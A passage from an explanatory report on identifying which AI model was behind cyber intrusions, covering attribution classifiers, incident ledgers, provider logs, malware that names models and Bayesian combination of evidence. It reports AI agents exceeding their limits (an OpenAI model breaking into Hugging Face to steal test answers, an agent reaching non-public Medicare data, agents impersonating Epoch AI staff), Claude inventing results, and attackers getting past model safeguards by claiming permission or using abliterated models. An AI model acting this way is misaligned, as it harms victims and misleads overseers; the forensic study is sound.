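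Yan and colleagues tested this by removing some of their 25 models from the reference data. They set the threshold by deciding how often they would tolerate rejecting a model that was in fact on the list. With 20 known models, five unknown ones and 30 questions, a stricter threshold caught more unknown models but named fewer of the known ones:

| Target rate of false rejections | Unknown models rejected | Known models correctly named |
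|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.7% | 98.6% |
| 5% | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 94.5% | 89.8% |

The best threshold depends on how common unknown models are. Suppose 1,000 agents visit the service and half of them use unknown models. With the 5% target, CAPTA would name the correct model for about 474 of the agents using known models and wrongly give a known model's name to about 51 of the others, so roughly one name in ten would be wrong. With the 1% target, about one in six would be wrong, and with the 10% target, about one in 17. If only a tenth of the agents used unknown models, about 2% or less of the names would be wrong with any of the three targets.

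A longer list of known models also makes unknown ones harder to detect, because an unknown model is more likely to resemble one on the list. With five known models and 20 unknown ones, CAPTA rejected 97.9% of the unknown models at the 5% target, compared with 89.9% above. An investigator who adds candidates to avoid missing the true source will therefore get more false matches if that source is still not on the list.

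The researchers apparently questioned the models in this test directly, without a harness. A warning like OpenClaw's could make a known model's answers look unfamiliar and lead CAPTA to reject it, so the false rejection rate may be higher in practice than the target.

Open-set results for coding agents were weaker. Wang and colleagues tested the system on 16 known models and four unknown ones from the same families. Depending on the harness, it correctly named 71% to 76% of samples from known models and rejected 85% to 88% of those from unknown models. When the researchers divided their calibration data differently, the system mistook 2.5% of the unknown samples for known models' work, but it correctly named 58.8% of the known ones.

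Passive observation of web browsing did worse still. Lugoloobi and colleagues removed one model at a time from the training data and measured how often the classifier rated a session by the missing model as more suspicious than a session by a known one. Guessing would give 50%. The best result was 84%, for GPT-5.4, but many were not far above 60%. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when the classifier had been trained on it. When it was left out, the figure was between 38% and 47% on three of the four sets of tasks, which suggests that a model the classifier recognises easily after training on samples of it can still pass for another model without them.

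Li and colleagues use a threshold rule that accepts the best match only if it is clearly better than the second-best. This protects against naming one of two equally good candidates, but it could also return "unknown" when the two are versions of the same model and the family is hardly in doubt. Investigators would then lose useful information unless they also looked at the closest candidates.

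## What identified the model in real intrusions

A public ledger called *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 289 attacks since January 2023 in which attackers used AI, according to published reports, or are credibly suspected of using it. Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, runs it. As of 17 November 2026, the ledger named a model for 119 of the attacks, or 41%. It grades each attack by the strength of the evidence:

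| Grade | Attacks | Evidence that the attacker used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 146 | The model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states it, with support such as provider logs, recovered prompts or malware that calls a model |
| Strong | 110 | A credible security company or agency infers it from traces such as comments typical of a model |
| Suspected | 33 | The evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claim |

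The grades cover the use of AI in general, so an attack can be "confirmed" even if nobody knows which model the attacker used. Some of the attacks may not have involved a language model. Of the first 46 entries, which run to February 2025, 21 have short titles that mention faked voices, faces or pictures.

Of the same 46 entries, eleven have ChatGPT or Gemini in the title, and all eleven are graded "confirmed". The company that ran the model supplied the name each time, OpenAI in ten cases and Google in one. Entries about scripts that analysts judged to be machine-written are mostly graded "strong", and their titles use only the general terms "LLM", "GenAI" or "AI". Even the eleven names are not very specific, since ChatGPT is a service that has run on many GPT models.

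The ledger includes only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote about. Suppose attackers carried out 100 intrusions with a hosted model and 100 with an open-weight model on their own machines. If the hosted model's provider detected and published 30 of the first hundred, and investigators recovered enough evidence to name the model in five of the second, the hosted model would appear six times as often despite equal use. Most entries also depend on one account of events. A single independent publisher reported 201 of them, two or more reported 57, and 31 appear only in an incident database.

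Miessler keeps a similar index for harnesses. It covers 154 open-source harnesses designed for offensive security work, 14 of which have turned up in real attacks by 26 groups (Miessler, 2026, *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*). The list is short enough for an investigator to check, but it leaves out general-purpose tools such as Claude Code.

### Records kept by the provider

A provider's log is the most direct evidence of which model an attacker used, because it can record the request, the model that processed it and the account billed for it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is based on such records. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group it calls GTG-1002 was using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic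 confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded. Over ten days, it mapped the operation, closed accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

The operators told Claude they worked for security companies and were running defensive tests. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually. At the busiest moments, Claude received several requests per second, too many for a person to type. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved steps such as moving from scanning to exploitation.

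The victims would have seen much less. The attackers relied mainly on standard open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, which human intruders also use. A high rate of requests might have suggested automation, but ordinary scanning software also sends requests quickly. Anthropic's account mentions no victim who recognised Claude before Anthropic contacted them.

The account covers all four questions, but some answers are better supported than others. The logs directly show which accounts were used, that the actor used Claude Code, and that the model was Claude, though Anthropic doesn't say which version. Anthropic identifies the actor as a Chinese state-sponsored group but doesn't give its evidence, and the use of Claude doesn't by itself point to any country.

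Even a complete log can mislead, because Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting stolen passwords that did not work. Investigators can rely on the log for what Claude wrote, but they need to examine the victim's systems to find out what happened there. Anthropic also acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude, so its records would not include any work that GTG-1002 gave to another company's model.

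### A victim who could not name the model

Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 intrusion before the developer came forward, which makes it a better test of what a victim can discover alone. Using its own AI tools, the company concluded that an autonomous agent system had driven the whole attack. The agents had worked from short-lived sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, and had controlled the operation through public services. But Hugging Face had not determined which model was involved, or even whether it was hosted or open-weight, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*.

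A set of credentials linked the intrusion to OpenAI. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from OpenAI's August talk at the Black Hat security conference. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some of OpenAI's credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder had used them. The credentials appeared both in OpenAI's evidence of what its agents had done and in Hugging Face's evidence of what had happened on its servers.

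A match like this is much stronger evidence than a match of style, because two unrelated intrusions would almost never involve the same secret string by chance. But if an outsider had stolen OpenAI's credentials, the same match would have wrongly implicated the company. OpenAI's knowledge of its own agents' activity removed that doubt.

*5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that OpenAI named two source models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released.

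Motive would have been a poor guide too. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, reports that the model broke in to steal the answers to a test it was taking. In a similar incident in October 2026, agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* traces the incident to a third party's alignment evaluation and names the company involved, Trajectory Labs.

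### A breach found in the developer's archive

In another case, the developer found an intrusion that the victim had apparently missed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards that public models usually have. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it retrieved both public and non-public data from a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency.

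OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The message went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The timeline contains no earlier sign that the agency had noticed an intruder, let alone identified a model.

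Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability. That supports OpenAI's account, but it isn't independent evidence that an OpenAI model used it. OpenAI's admission is still credible, since a company has little reason to invent a breach that embarrasses it. However, in its email to the agency, OpenAI referred only to "an OpenAI model", without specifying which one.

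What the agent did is in dispute. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had found a way around blocks that repeatedly stopped its requests. But *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that archived versions of the portal's code directed visitors to an address that required no login. The agent may simply have gone where the site sent it. The logs could probably settle the question, but by late September neither OpenAI nor the government had released them.

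Providers can also overlook incidents in their own records. Anthropic's first review of its cybersecurity tests missed a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed a real system. Finding that case led to a review of 481 million evaluation transcripts, according to *Anthropic Finds 4th Claude AI Hacking Incident Missed in Earlier Review* (Waqas, 2026).

A provider that finds nothing in its logs has therefore given weaker evidence than one that finds the session. Suppose the freight company's investigators think there is a 50% chance that Claude wrote the script, and that Anthropic's search would find the session in four out of five cases where Claude did write it. If the search finds nothing, the probability that Claude wrote the script falls to about 17%. A search for one short script among millions of customers' requests might easily find fewer than four out of five.

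### Logs and servers that attackers leave exposed

Attackers sometimes keep logs of their own prompts, and *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes logs that Cisco Talos collected from attackers' machines. Most of the attackers got past a model's safeguards by simply saying they had permission. One gave up on a censored model and switched to an uncensored version, which completed the task. In another case, a model objected to helping with attacks that overwhelm websites with traffic, but only after the tools were finished.

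Such logs are good evidence of which harness the attacker used, because the harness creates them, and they can contain the requests that led to a particular script. They may also identify the person, as the request for help with a résumé did in the case of the stolen Claude copies. Their main weakness is that the attacker controls the machine and can delete a log, edit it or copy in somebody else's. And if the harness reached its model through a reseller, the log may record only the model the attacker requested, as the freight company's configuration file did.

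Exposed servers can connect AI conversations to the rest of an operation. The security company SOCRadar found seven servers linked to affiliates of two ransomware groups, INC and The Gentlemen. Affiliates are criminals who carry out attacks with a group's software. According to *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026), the servers held 8,257 AI messages, stolen credentials and 46 builds of encryption programs. When conversations, tools and stolen data are in one place, an investigator has much less need to compare writing styles. But affiliates of one group may prefer different models, so one affiliate's server is weak evidence of which model was used in the group's next intrusion.

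Without the conversations, the files on a server can be hard to interpret. *Countering AI with AI* (Chen, 2026) describes a server that Talos linked to UAT-10147, a Chinese-speaking group. It held 6,360 files, including attack scripts, password lists and scan logs. Talos judged that 209 of the files, about 3%, showed strong signs that AI had helped to create them. The rest were possibly AI-assisted or had mixed or inconclusive characteristics. These judgements do not match the 209 files to particular models.

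The error rate matters even for that limited conclusion. If the assessment wrongly flagged 1% of files written without AI, a server with 6,360 such files would produce about 64 false positives. Talos used language models to help with the analysis and found them good at summarising scripts and matching scripts to their output. Judgements about AI authorship needed much more human checking because the risk of an unsupported conclusion was higher. The server also held attack code that other people had published. If one of them had used a model, the signs of AI in that file would not show what UAT-10147 used.

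### Twelve agents with different models

Acronis' *BOSSAI* (November 2026) describes an operation that cannot be attributed to a single model. One person in Taiwan ran 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Acronis could examine the whole system and confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services providers.

The operator used commercial models to build the infrastructure, but those models repeatedly refused to look for vulnerabilities or exploit them. Several responded with requests for proof that the work was legal. Chinese open-source models also refused, and some of their responses included lectures about cyber law. The operator then locally ran "abliterated" models, which had been altered to stop them from refusing. These were less capable and made many mistakes.

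The commercial providers could therefore have had records of the preparation, but no provider had a record of the attacks that the local models carried out. A victim who recovered two scripts from the operation might correctly trace them to two different models. An abliterated model probably still writes much like the original, so the style of its code could also point to the wrong company, perhaps one whose model had refused the same request.

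The agents' independence also makes the human operator harder to understand. The operator had told the agents not to ask for guidance, and the agents skipped some potential targets, including a Honduran military base, because they considered them out of scope. An investigator who inferred the operator's aims from the list of victims would have mistaken some of the agents' decisions for the operator's.

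### Malware that names its model

Some malware asks a model for instructions while it runs. To do so it needs a model's name and an address, and an analyst who takes the program apart can read both. Three programs discovered in 2025 used this method:

| Program | Model named in the code | Where the model ran |
|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Hugging Face's hosting service |
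| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini 1.5 Flash, latest version | Google |
| PromptLock | gpt-oss-20b | A server chosen by the operator |

Ukraine's computer emergency team found LAMEHUG in emails sent to government bodies in July 2025. The program sent written descriptions of tasks to the model Qwen, which returned commands to carry them out. The team attributed the campaign to the Russian group APT28 with moderate confidence. Knowing that the model was Qwen contributed little to that conclusion, since anyone could use it. Alibaba had developed Qwen, but the requests went through Hugging Face, so Hugging Face was the company likely to have logs.

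PROMPTFLUX, a program Google described in November 2025, prompted Gemini to rewrite the program's code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. It contained an access key that could lead Google to an account. Google considered the program experimental and disabled the resources connected with it. The model name the program requested included the word "latest", so Google's service selected which version answered. An analyst who found the program months later would have needed Google's records to determine which version produced a given reply.

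PromptLock shows that it is possible to identify the model correctly and still misjudge the actor. The security company ESET announced it in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware. The program contained prompts for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which wrote scripts to search, copy and encrypt files. ESET said the program looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work. It turned out to be a research prototype from New York University, whose researchers had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. The AI component worked as ESET had described, but there was no criminal group and no known victim.

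The model name in a program, like the word "Opus" in the freight company's file, shows which model the programmer requested, but an operator who controls the server can give any model that name. Investigators who captured a prompt and its reply would have a sample for a style comparison, but the name in the code would usually be the better starting point.

### What investigators have inferred from style

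Investigators who have only the finished code or text publish much more general conclusions. In April 2024 the security company Proofpoint reported on a criminal group called TA547, which had sent malware to German organisations. One of the group's scripts had a precise, grammatically correct comment above each part of the code. Proofpoint suspected the involvement of a language model, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. It said the group might have used a model only to rewrite the script, or might have copied the script from someone else who had used one.

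HP reached a similar conclusion about scripts that infected French-speaking users with AsyncRAT, a program for controlling computers remotely. Nearly every line had an explanatory comment, and the names of functions and variables were in French. HP considered these strong signs of generative AI. The French names also suggested that the attacker may have prompted the model in French. But the comments and names gave little indication of whether the model was ChatGPT, Mistral or something else.

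The ledger grades both cases "strong", which seems fair for the claim that AI was used. Google's analysis of the script with the made-up severity score and Sophos' judgement about the ransom negotiation also concerned whether AI was used.

No published case appears to show investigators naming a specific model from style alone, and no reliable case seems to exist even for a model family. The 119 attacks for which the ledger names a model could include an exception, since that total covers every kind of evidence. In the well-documented cases, the names came from provider records, recovered conversations, configuration files or malware.

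This absence means that nobody can calculate a success rate for identifying models by style in real intrusions. It doesn't prove that style is useless, since investigators who already have a log have little reason to test the method, and a company that suspected a particular model from style might not publish a guess about a competitor's product. Researchers could test the method by taking attacks whose source model is known from logs, hiding the logs, and asking analysts to identify the model from the code and commands. Cisco Talos's prompt logs might provide suitable cases, at least where the tool had reached the model directly.

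### Where the records run out

Open-weight models that are run privately leave no provider log, as in the BOSSAI case. When an attacker uses stolen access to a hosted model, the provider's log points to somebody else. Three of the ledger's first 46 entries involve this kind of theft, which security companies call LLMjacking.

When an attacker uses models from more than one company, each company holds only part of the evidence. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, describes the attacker who used two companies' agents against 14 businesses. If only Anthropic had searched its records, it could have found evidence of Claude's involvement and still missed everything Codex did. Investigators therefore have reason to keep asking other providers after one reports a positive result.

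Customers may also have asked a provider not to keep their prompts, but this setting does not prove that no record exists. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that the security company Dragos planted canary tokens in two million AI prompts as an experiment. A canary token is a unique piece of bait, such as a web address or a password, that alerts its owner when somebody uses it. The tokens revealed three breaches at providers, theft of prompts, and services that ignored settings for zero data retention.

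Ignored settings could help an investigator by leaving records that should not exist. Stolen prompts could mislead the investigator, because a criminal could plant another customer's prompts on a server to suggest that the customer had planned an attack. A recovered prompt is therefore more convincing if its time and content match both the provider's log and the commands run on the victim's network.

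The freight company's best lead may be the access key in the configuration file. But the file also contains a reseller's web address, so the reseller probably issued the key and Anthropic may not recognise it. The investigators would have to ask the reseller which customer held the key and which company's model it had used to answer that customer's requests. Even if the reseller had really bought access to Opus, Anthropic might have logged thousands of customers' requests under the reseller's single account. If the reseller or Anthropic had kept those requests, the investigators could search them for passages from the script and commands from the night of the intrusion.

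## Applying the combination methods to models

Suppose the reseller ignores the freight company's letters and the access key leads nowhere. The investigators would have only the evidence they already hold, which they could combine in the same way as the evidence about Heron, Kestrel and Osprey. The illustrative case below changes one detail, so that the configuration file names a service that runs DeepSeek's models instead of Opus. The candidates are OpenAI, Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and "unknown", which stands for every other model, including Claude. Each starts with a probability of 20%.

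A classifier labels one script "OpenAI". The chance of that label for the four named families comes from AICD Bench, the test by Orel and colleagues on code from 77 models. The 15% for "unknown" is an assumption.

| Candidate | Prior | Chance of the label "OpenAI" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.2 | 0.807 | 0.161 | 61% |
| Qwen | 0.2 | 0.164 | 0.033 | 12% |
| DeepSeek | 0.2 | 0.131 | 0.026 | 10% |
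| Gemini | 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.012 | 5% |
| Unknown | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.030 | 11% |

### Four scripts with the same label

Suppose the intruder left four scripts and the classifier labels all of them "OpenAI". If the labels are independent, each candidate's likelihood is raised to the fourth power. OpenAI's likelihood becomes 0.807⁴, or 0.424, while the likelihoods of the other four candidates add up to 0.0015. OpenAI's probability rises to 99.6%.

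The labels are probably not independent. The attacker may have requested all four scripts in one session, with one set of instructions about comments and error handling, or the model may have copied the layout of its first script into the rest. If those instructions made a Qwen model write like an OpenAI model in one script, they would probably do so in the others. If the labels are completely dependent, the last three add nothing, and OpenAI stays at 61%. The weights that Teuwen suggests for overlapping reports cover the cases in between. If the four scripts contain as much evidence as two independent ones, each label gets a weight of one half, and OpenAI's probability is 90%.

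Nobody appears to have measured this overlap for scripts from a single intrusion, but a test on conversations gives a rough idea of how large it could be. White and colleagues' system scored a pair of conversations from the same agent above a pair from different agents about 77% of the time, and 94% of the time when it had 50 conversations per agent. If the scores follow bell curves, 50 independent conversations should have made the ranking almost perfect, and about five would have been enough to reach 94%. The way the system combined its scores may explain part of the shortfall, but anyone who had counted the conversations as 50 separate pieces of evidence would have been far too confident.

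Investigators can treat the four scripts as one piece of evidence, which avoids guessing at the overlap. They would ask each candidate model for four related scripts in one session, repeat this several hundred times, and count how often the classifier labels all four "OpenAI". If that happens in 8% of Qwen's sessions, the likelihood for Qwen is 0.08, whereas multiplying the single-script figures would give 0.0007.

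### A file that names another model

The configuration file points to DeepSeek. This example assumes that investigators would find such a file 90% of the time if a DeepSeek model was responsible, and 5% of the time if any other candidate was. Bayes' rule updates the result for one script by multiplying DeepSeek's 10% by 0.9 and OpenAI's 61% by 0.05. After rescaling so the probabilities total 100%, DeepSeek has about 67% and OpenAI 23%.

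The opinion pools need a separate set of probabilities for the file. With equal priors, the file alone gives DeepSeek 82% and each other candidate 4.5%. The pools then merge these figures with the result for the script:

| Rule | DeepSeek | OpenAI | Other three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 67% | 23% | 11% |
| Linear pool | 46% | 33% | 21% |
| Logarithmic pool | 44% | 26% | 30% |

The Pairing Aggregator gives the same answer as the logarithmic pool here, because two reports form only one pair.

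DeepSeek's lead depends on the assumption that attackers who used other models would leave such a file only 5% of the time. If the rate is above about 15%, Bayes' rule puts OpenAI first. The attacker's server that Unit 42 examined shows how a file can point to the wrong model. Its configuration files for four AI tools listed GPT-5.4, Opus, DeepSeek and several other Chinese models, but session logs showed that DeepSeek had run the autonomous attacks. The ten entries in the Claude Code history were only model checks, connection tests and a request to install a package. An investigator who had found only the Claude Code file would have named Opus, which the attacker had barely used. The freight company's original file looks much like that one, with Claude Code, Opus and a reseller's address.

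### When two models did the work

All three rules assume that a single model accounts for both the script and the file. But an OpenAI model may have written the script while a DeepSeek model ran the attack, and the rules can't identify this combination if they list only single models as candidates.

The attacker in Unit 42's case may have divided the work in this way. DeepSeek ran the autonomous attacks, and there were signs that OpenAI's Codex had worked in the folders where the attacker developed exploits. Unit 42 could not confirm this because it recovered no Codex chat logs. The data thefts it confirmed came from separate manual operations, so the candidates for any log of commands should also include "no model".

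AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a clearer division of labour. A Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries with the help of models from at least two companies. The attacker used one model to build most of the tools and plan the attacks, and another for help moving through particular networks. The attacker once gave the second model a victim's complete network layout and working passwords. AWS did not name the models, but CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* lists DeepSeek and Claude among them. A victim who correctly traced the attacker's scanning tool to one company might never have asked the other company for its logs, even if those logs contained the victim's passwords.

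Several models can even contribute to a single action. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, malware that can operate without human commands. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) reports that it consults DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before each action and can continue if one of them is unavailable. Cisco Talos could not determine whether anyone had used it against a real target. If anyone did, there might be no single model that chose a particular command.

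The simplest solution is to attribute each artifact separately. There is a 61% chance that an OpenAI model wrote the script and, based on the file, an 82% chance that a DeepSeek model ran the attack. These figures do not conflict, because the model that ran the attack may not be the one that wrote the script.

However, separate answers ignore the possibility that the attacker used one model for everything, in which case evidence about the script is also evidence about the attack. To allow for this, investigators can make pairs of models the candidates. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that one model did both jobs. They divide that 50% equally among the five pairs in which both models are the same, and the other 50% among the 20 mixed pairs. Each pair's likelihood is the chance of the label, given the model that wrote the script, times the chance of the file, given the model that ran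 the attack. For an OpenAI script and a DeepSeek attack, the product is 0.025 × 0.807 × 0.9, or 0.018. For DeepSeek in both roles it is 0.1 × 0.131 × 0.9, or 0.012. After rescaling, the leading pairs are:

| Wrote the script | Ran the attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | DeepSeek | 37% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 24% |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | 8% |
| All 22 other pairs | | 31% |

Adding up the pairs gives a 51% probability that OpenAI's model wrote the script and a 78% probability that DeepSeek's ran the attack. The investigators therefore have good reason to contact both companies, which the single-model result would have obscured. But the table depends on their estimate of a 50% chance that one model did both jobs. If that estimate were 90%, the mixed pair at the top would fall to 10%, and DeepSeek in both roles would rise to 56%.

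### Models that learned from other models

The candidate set includes "unknown", and the 15% chance that an unknown model's script would get the label "OpenAI" is a guess. Among the seven other model families in AICD Bench, that rate ranges from 0.8% for StarCoder to 21.7% for Phi. Using any rate in that range keeps OpenAI's probability between 58% and 69%. The guess matters much more if the unknown model's scripts resemble those of OpenAI's models. If 80% of them would get the label, OpenAI and the unknown model each have a probability of 41%.

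Distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), could produce such a model. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested prose from six students whose teachers were documented. Their system, ATLAS, classified each text as GPT, Claude or Gemini. For every student, it assigned most of the texts, between 63% and 94%, to its teacher's family. Two students of GPT resembled it even though they were built on different base models.

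ATLAS also found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro most resembled GPT in 90.6% of its texts, and that Kimi-K2.6 most resembled Claude in 85.2%. This does not prove that either learned from those models, since the three families were the only choices. DeepSeek can also be told apart from GPT when samples from both are available. In the C programming test, a classifier with such samples recognised about nine in ten of DeepSeek's programs. But the ATLAS results suggest which family would be wrongly identified if the real model were missing from the list of candidates. DeepSeek's text, for example, would probably count as evidence for OpenAI.

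Further training does not necessarily remove the resemblance. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examined twelve public models descended from students of DeepSeek R1. Ten had been trained further without new answers from R1, and the method still identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve. But *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that simple measures of similarity between a student's and a teacher's outputs are not enough to identify the teacher. Both findings can be true if distillation leaves a trace that a sensitive test can detect across many answers, while student and teacher still differ in most obvious ways. The danger for investigators is therefore greatest when the text is short and the list of candidate models omits the student. Investigators can reduce it by adding samples from the best-known students of each major model.

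### Choosing a prior

Equal priors are easy to defend as a starting point, but they imply that attackers are as likely to use Gemini as DeepSeek. The alternatives are to base priors on how often people use each model or on counts of past incidents, but both have serious faults.

Incident counts, such as those in *AI Hacking Incidents*, leave out unreported attacks. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, argues that this lowers the counts for Chinese models in particular, because the companies behind them do not report criminal use of their products. Lee also describes an attack in July 2026 in which up to eight AI agents mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems and compromised at least 85 accounts. Dream, the Israeli company that described the attack, could not determine which model the agents used, so the attack cannot be added to any model's count.

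A model's general popularity is a poor guide to how often attackers use it, because attackers want a model that will help them. Unit 42 believes that the safeguards on Western models probably pushed the attacker it investigated towards DeepSeek, the most permissive option. But many attackers have got past those safeguards by claiming to have permission, so a prior based only on permissiveness would be wrong too. Nobody appears to have published reliable figures for the share of attackers who use each model.

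The invented priors below show how much the choice matters. The last column gives OpenAI's probability after the label on one script.

| Basis for the prior | OpenAI | Qwen | DeepSeek | Gemini | Unknown | OpenAI after the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 61% |
| Reported incidents | 40% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 84% |
| Weak safeguards | 10% | 20% | 40% | 5% | 25% | 39% |

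Investigators might also adjust the prior probability of each model based on who they suspect carried out the attack. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began delegating routine work to AI. If the freight company suspects one of these groups, it could reasonably raise the prior for DeepSeek. It could not then treat a finding that DeepSeek was used as further evidence against that group, because the finding would rest partly on the original suspicion. The adjustment should be modest, since GTG-1002, which Anthropic identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group, used Claude.

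The safest course is to publish the likelihood ratios and show the result under several priors. If a conclusion holds under all of them, the choice of prior doesn't matter. Here, the conclusion "OpenAI probably wrote the script" does not hold under all of them.

### When a model changes

The likelihoods describe the versions of each model that the researchers sampled. Ko and colleagues tested what happens when the versions change, using passages of about 90 to 220 words of prose from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. ATLAS, the method they tested, adapts one open language model separately to each family's writing, then attributes a text to the family whose adapted model gives it the highest probability. They trained it on the oldest of four versions in each family and tested it on the other three.

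The last column of the table converts each accuracy into a likelihood ratio for the named family over any other single family, assuming errors are spread evenly.

| Test | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Same versions, same kinds of text | 99.7% | 1,400 |
| Same versions, new kinds of text | 98.0% | 190 |
| New versions, same kinds of text | 84.3% | 21 |
| New versions, new kinds of text | 74.3% | 12 |

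An investigator who used the first figure for a newer model would overstate the evidence more than sixtyfold. A ratio of 12 is still useful, and ATLAS did much better than the nine other methods it was compared with. The best of those nine was right 72.0% of the time on new versions, and 65.3% when the kind of text changed too. Part of ATLAS's advantage came from limiting how much any one token could affect the result, just as the linear pool limits the effect of one very confident analyst.

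The freight company's investigators should therefore work out when the attacker created the script and sample the model versions available at that time. They should do this soon, because a provider may withdraw a version before they have enough samples.

### Imitation and planted evidence

An attacker could also make one model's output look like another's. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, tested this on summaries by Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT. Classifiers identified the source of the unaltered summaries 85.9% of the time. The researchers then built ForgePrint in three stages:

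1. They compared summaries of the same documents to find habits that separate each pair of models, such as GPT's longer sentences.
2. A large model used these differences to rewrite summaries in several ways, and a classifier selected the most convincing rewrites.
3. A small model learned from the selected examples to make the change in one step.

In the final test, classifiers that played no part in the training attributed 60.8% of ForgePrint's rewrites to the model it was imitating, compared with 33.1% for the best earlier method. Claude was the hardest model to imitate, with an average success rate of 39.7%, ranging from 5% for summaries of scientific papers to 70% for news. Starting from Gemma, an open-weight model, a version of ForgePrint with extra training passed its summaries off as the chosen commercial model's 68.3% of the time. An attacker could therefore run everything privately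 and leave a note that classifiers attribute to an OpenAI model.

Simply asking a model to imitate a style is much less effective. One prompting method fooled the classifiers only 14.7% of the time in the Gemma test. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) similarly found that GPT-4o, prompted to rewrite a text in a particular person's style, did not get past methods that check authorship. Good imitation seems to need training, which takes effort but only has to be done once, and someone could then share the finished tool.

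Suppose that 10% of attackers who use another model disguise their scripts as OpenAI's, and that each disguise works 60% of the time. The chance that a Qwen script is labelled "OpenAI" then rises from 0.164 to 0.9 × 0.164 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 0.21. If the chances for the other candidates are adjusted in the same way, OpenAI's probability falls from 61% to 54% for one script, and from 99.6% to 89% for four otherwise independent scripts. Disguise therefore most weakens conclusions that seemed nearly certain. The 60% is also a guess, because ForgePrint rewrote prose, whereas a disguised script has to keep working.

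Attackers currently have little reason to go to this trouble, since no published investigation appears to have named a model from style alone. Planting a configuration file is much easier. The file is also the stronger evidence in the illustrative case, favouring DeepSeek over OpenAI by 18 to 1, while the script favours OpenAI over DeepSeek by only 6 to 1.

A rule that trusts one kind of evidence first can hide such a conflict. Pasquini and colleagues' rule, for example, considers an agent's writing only if the agent gives no valid name. Suppose an agent says it runs on model A but writes like model B. The rule would report A. Bayes' rule also favours A, by about 10 to 1, if we use their accuracy figures of 89% for the name and 45% for the writing and assume that errors are spread evenly over the other 14 models. But if there is a 10% chance that an attacker using B would tell the agent to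 claim to be A, the odds become roughly even. The name-first rule would still report A, without indicating any uncertainty.

### Whether a weak probability is worth having

Researchers disagree about whether uncertain results like these help an investigation. Orel and colleagues consider current classifiers far from good enough for practical use. Yuan and colleagues conclude that text alone can mislead investigators about its source, even when a classifier does well on unaltered text. Rid and Buchanan warn that mathematics can conceal a lack of insight, which applies here because several inputs to the illustrative case are guesses.

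Teuwen takes a more favourable view of probabilities for human attackers. They are meant to give forensic experts a list of likely suspects, which can save time even if the first name is often wrong. A list of likely models can save time too. If investigators asked OpenAI, Qwen's developer, DeepSeek and Google for records in a random order, they would contact 2.5 companies on average to reach the right one, assuming it was among the four and could find the session. Following the order given by the one-script result would reduce the average to about 1.5.

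The two views are easier to reconcile if "weak" means uncertain rather than unreliable. A 61% probability is useful if such probabilities are right about 61% of the time. Nobody knows whether this one meets that standard, because it relies on code from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, an equal prior and a guess about unknown models. The critics are right that it should not settle anything, but it can help investigators decide what to do next, provided they keep looking after the first company says it found nothing.

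### How much certainty each use needs

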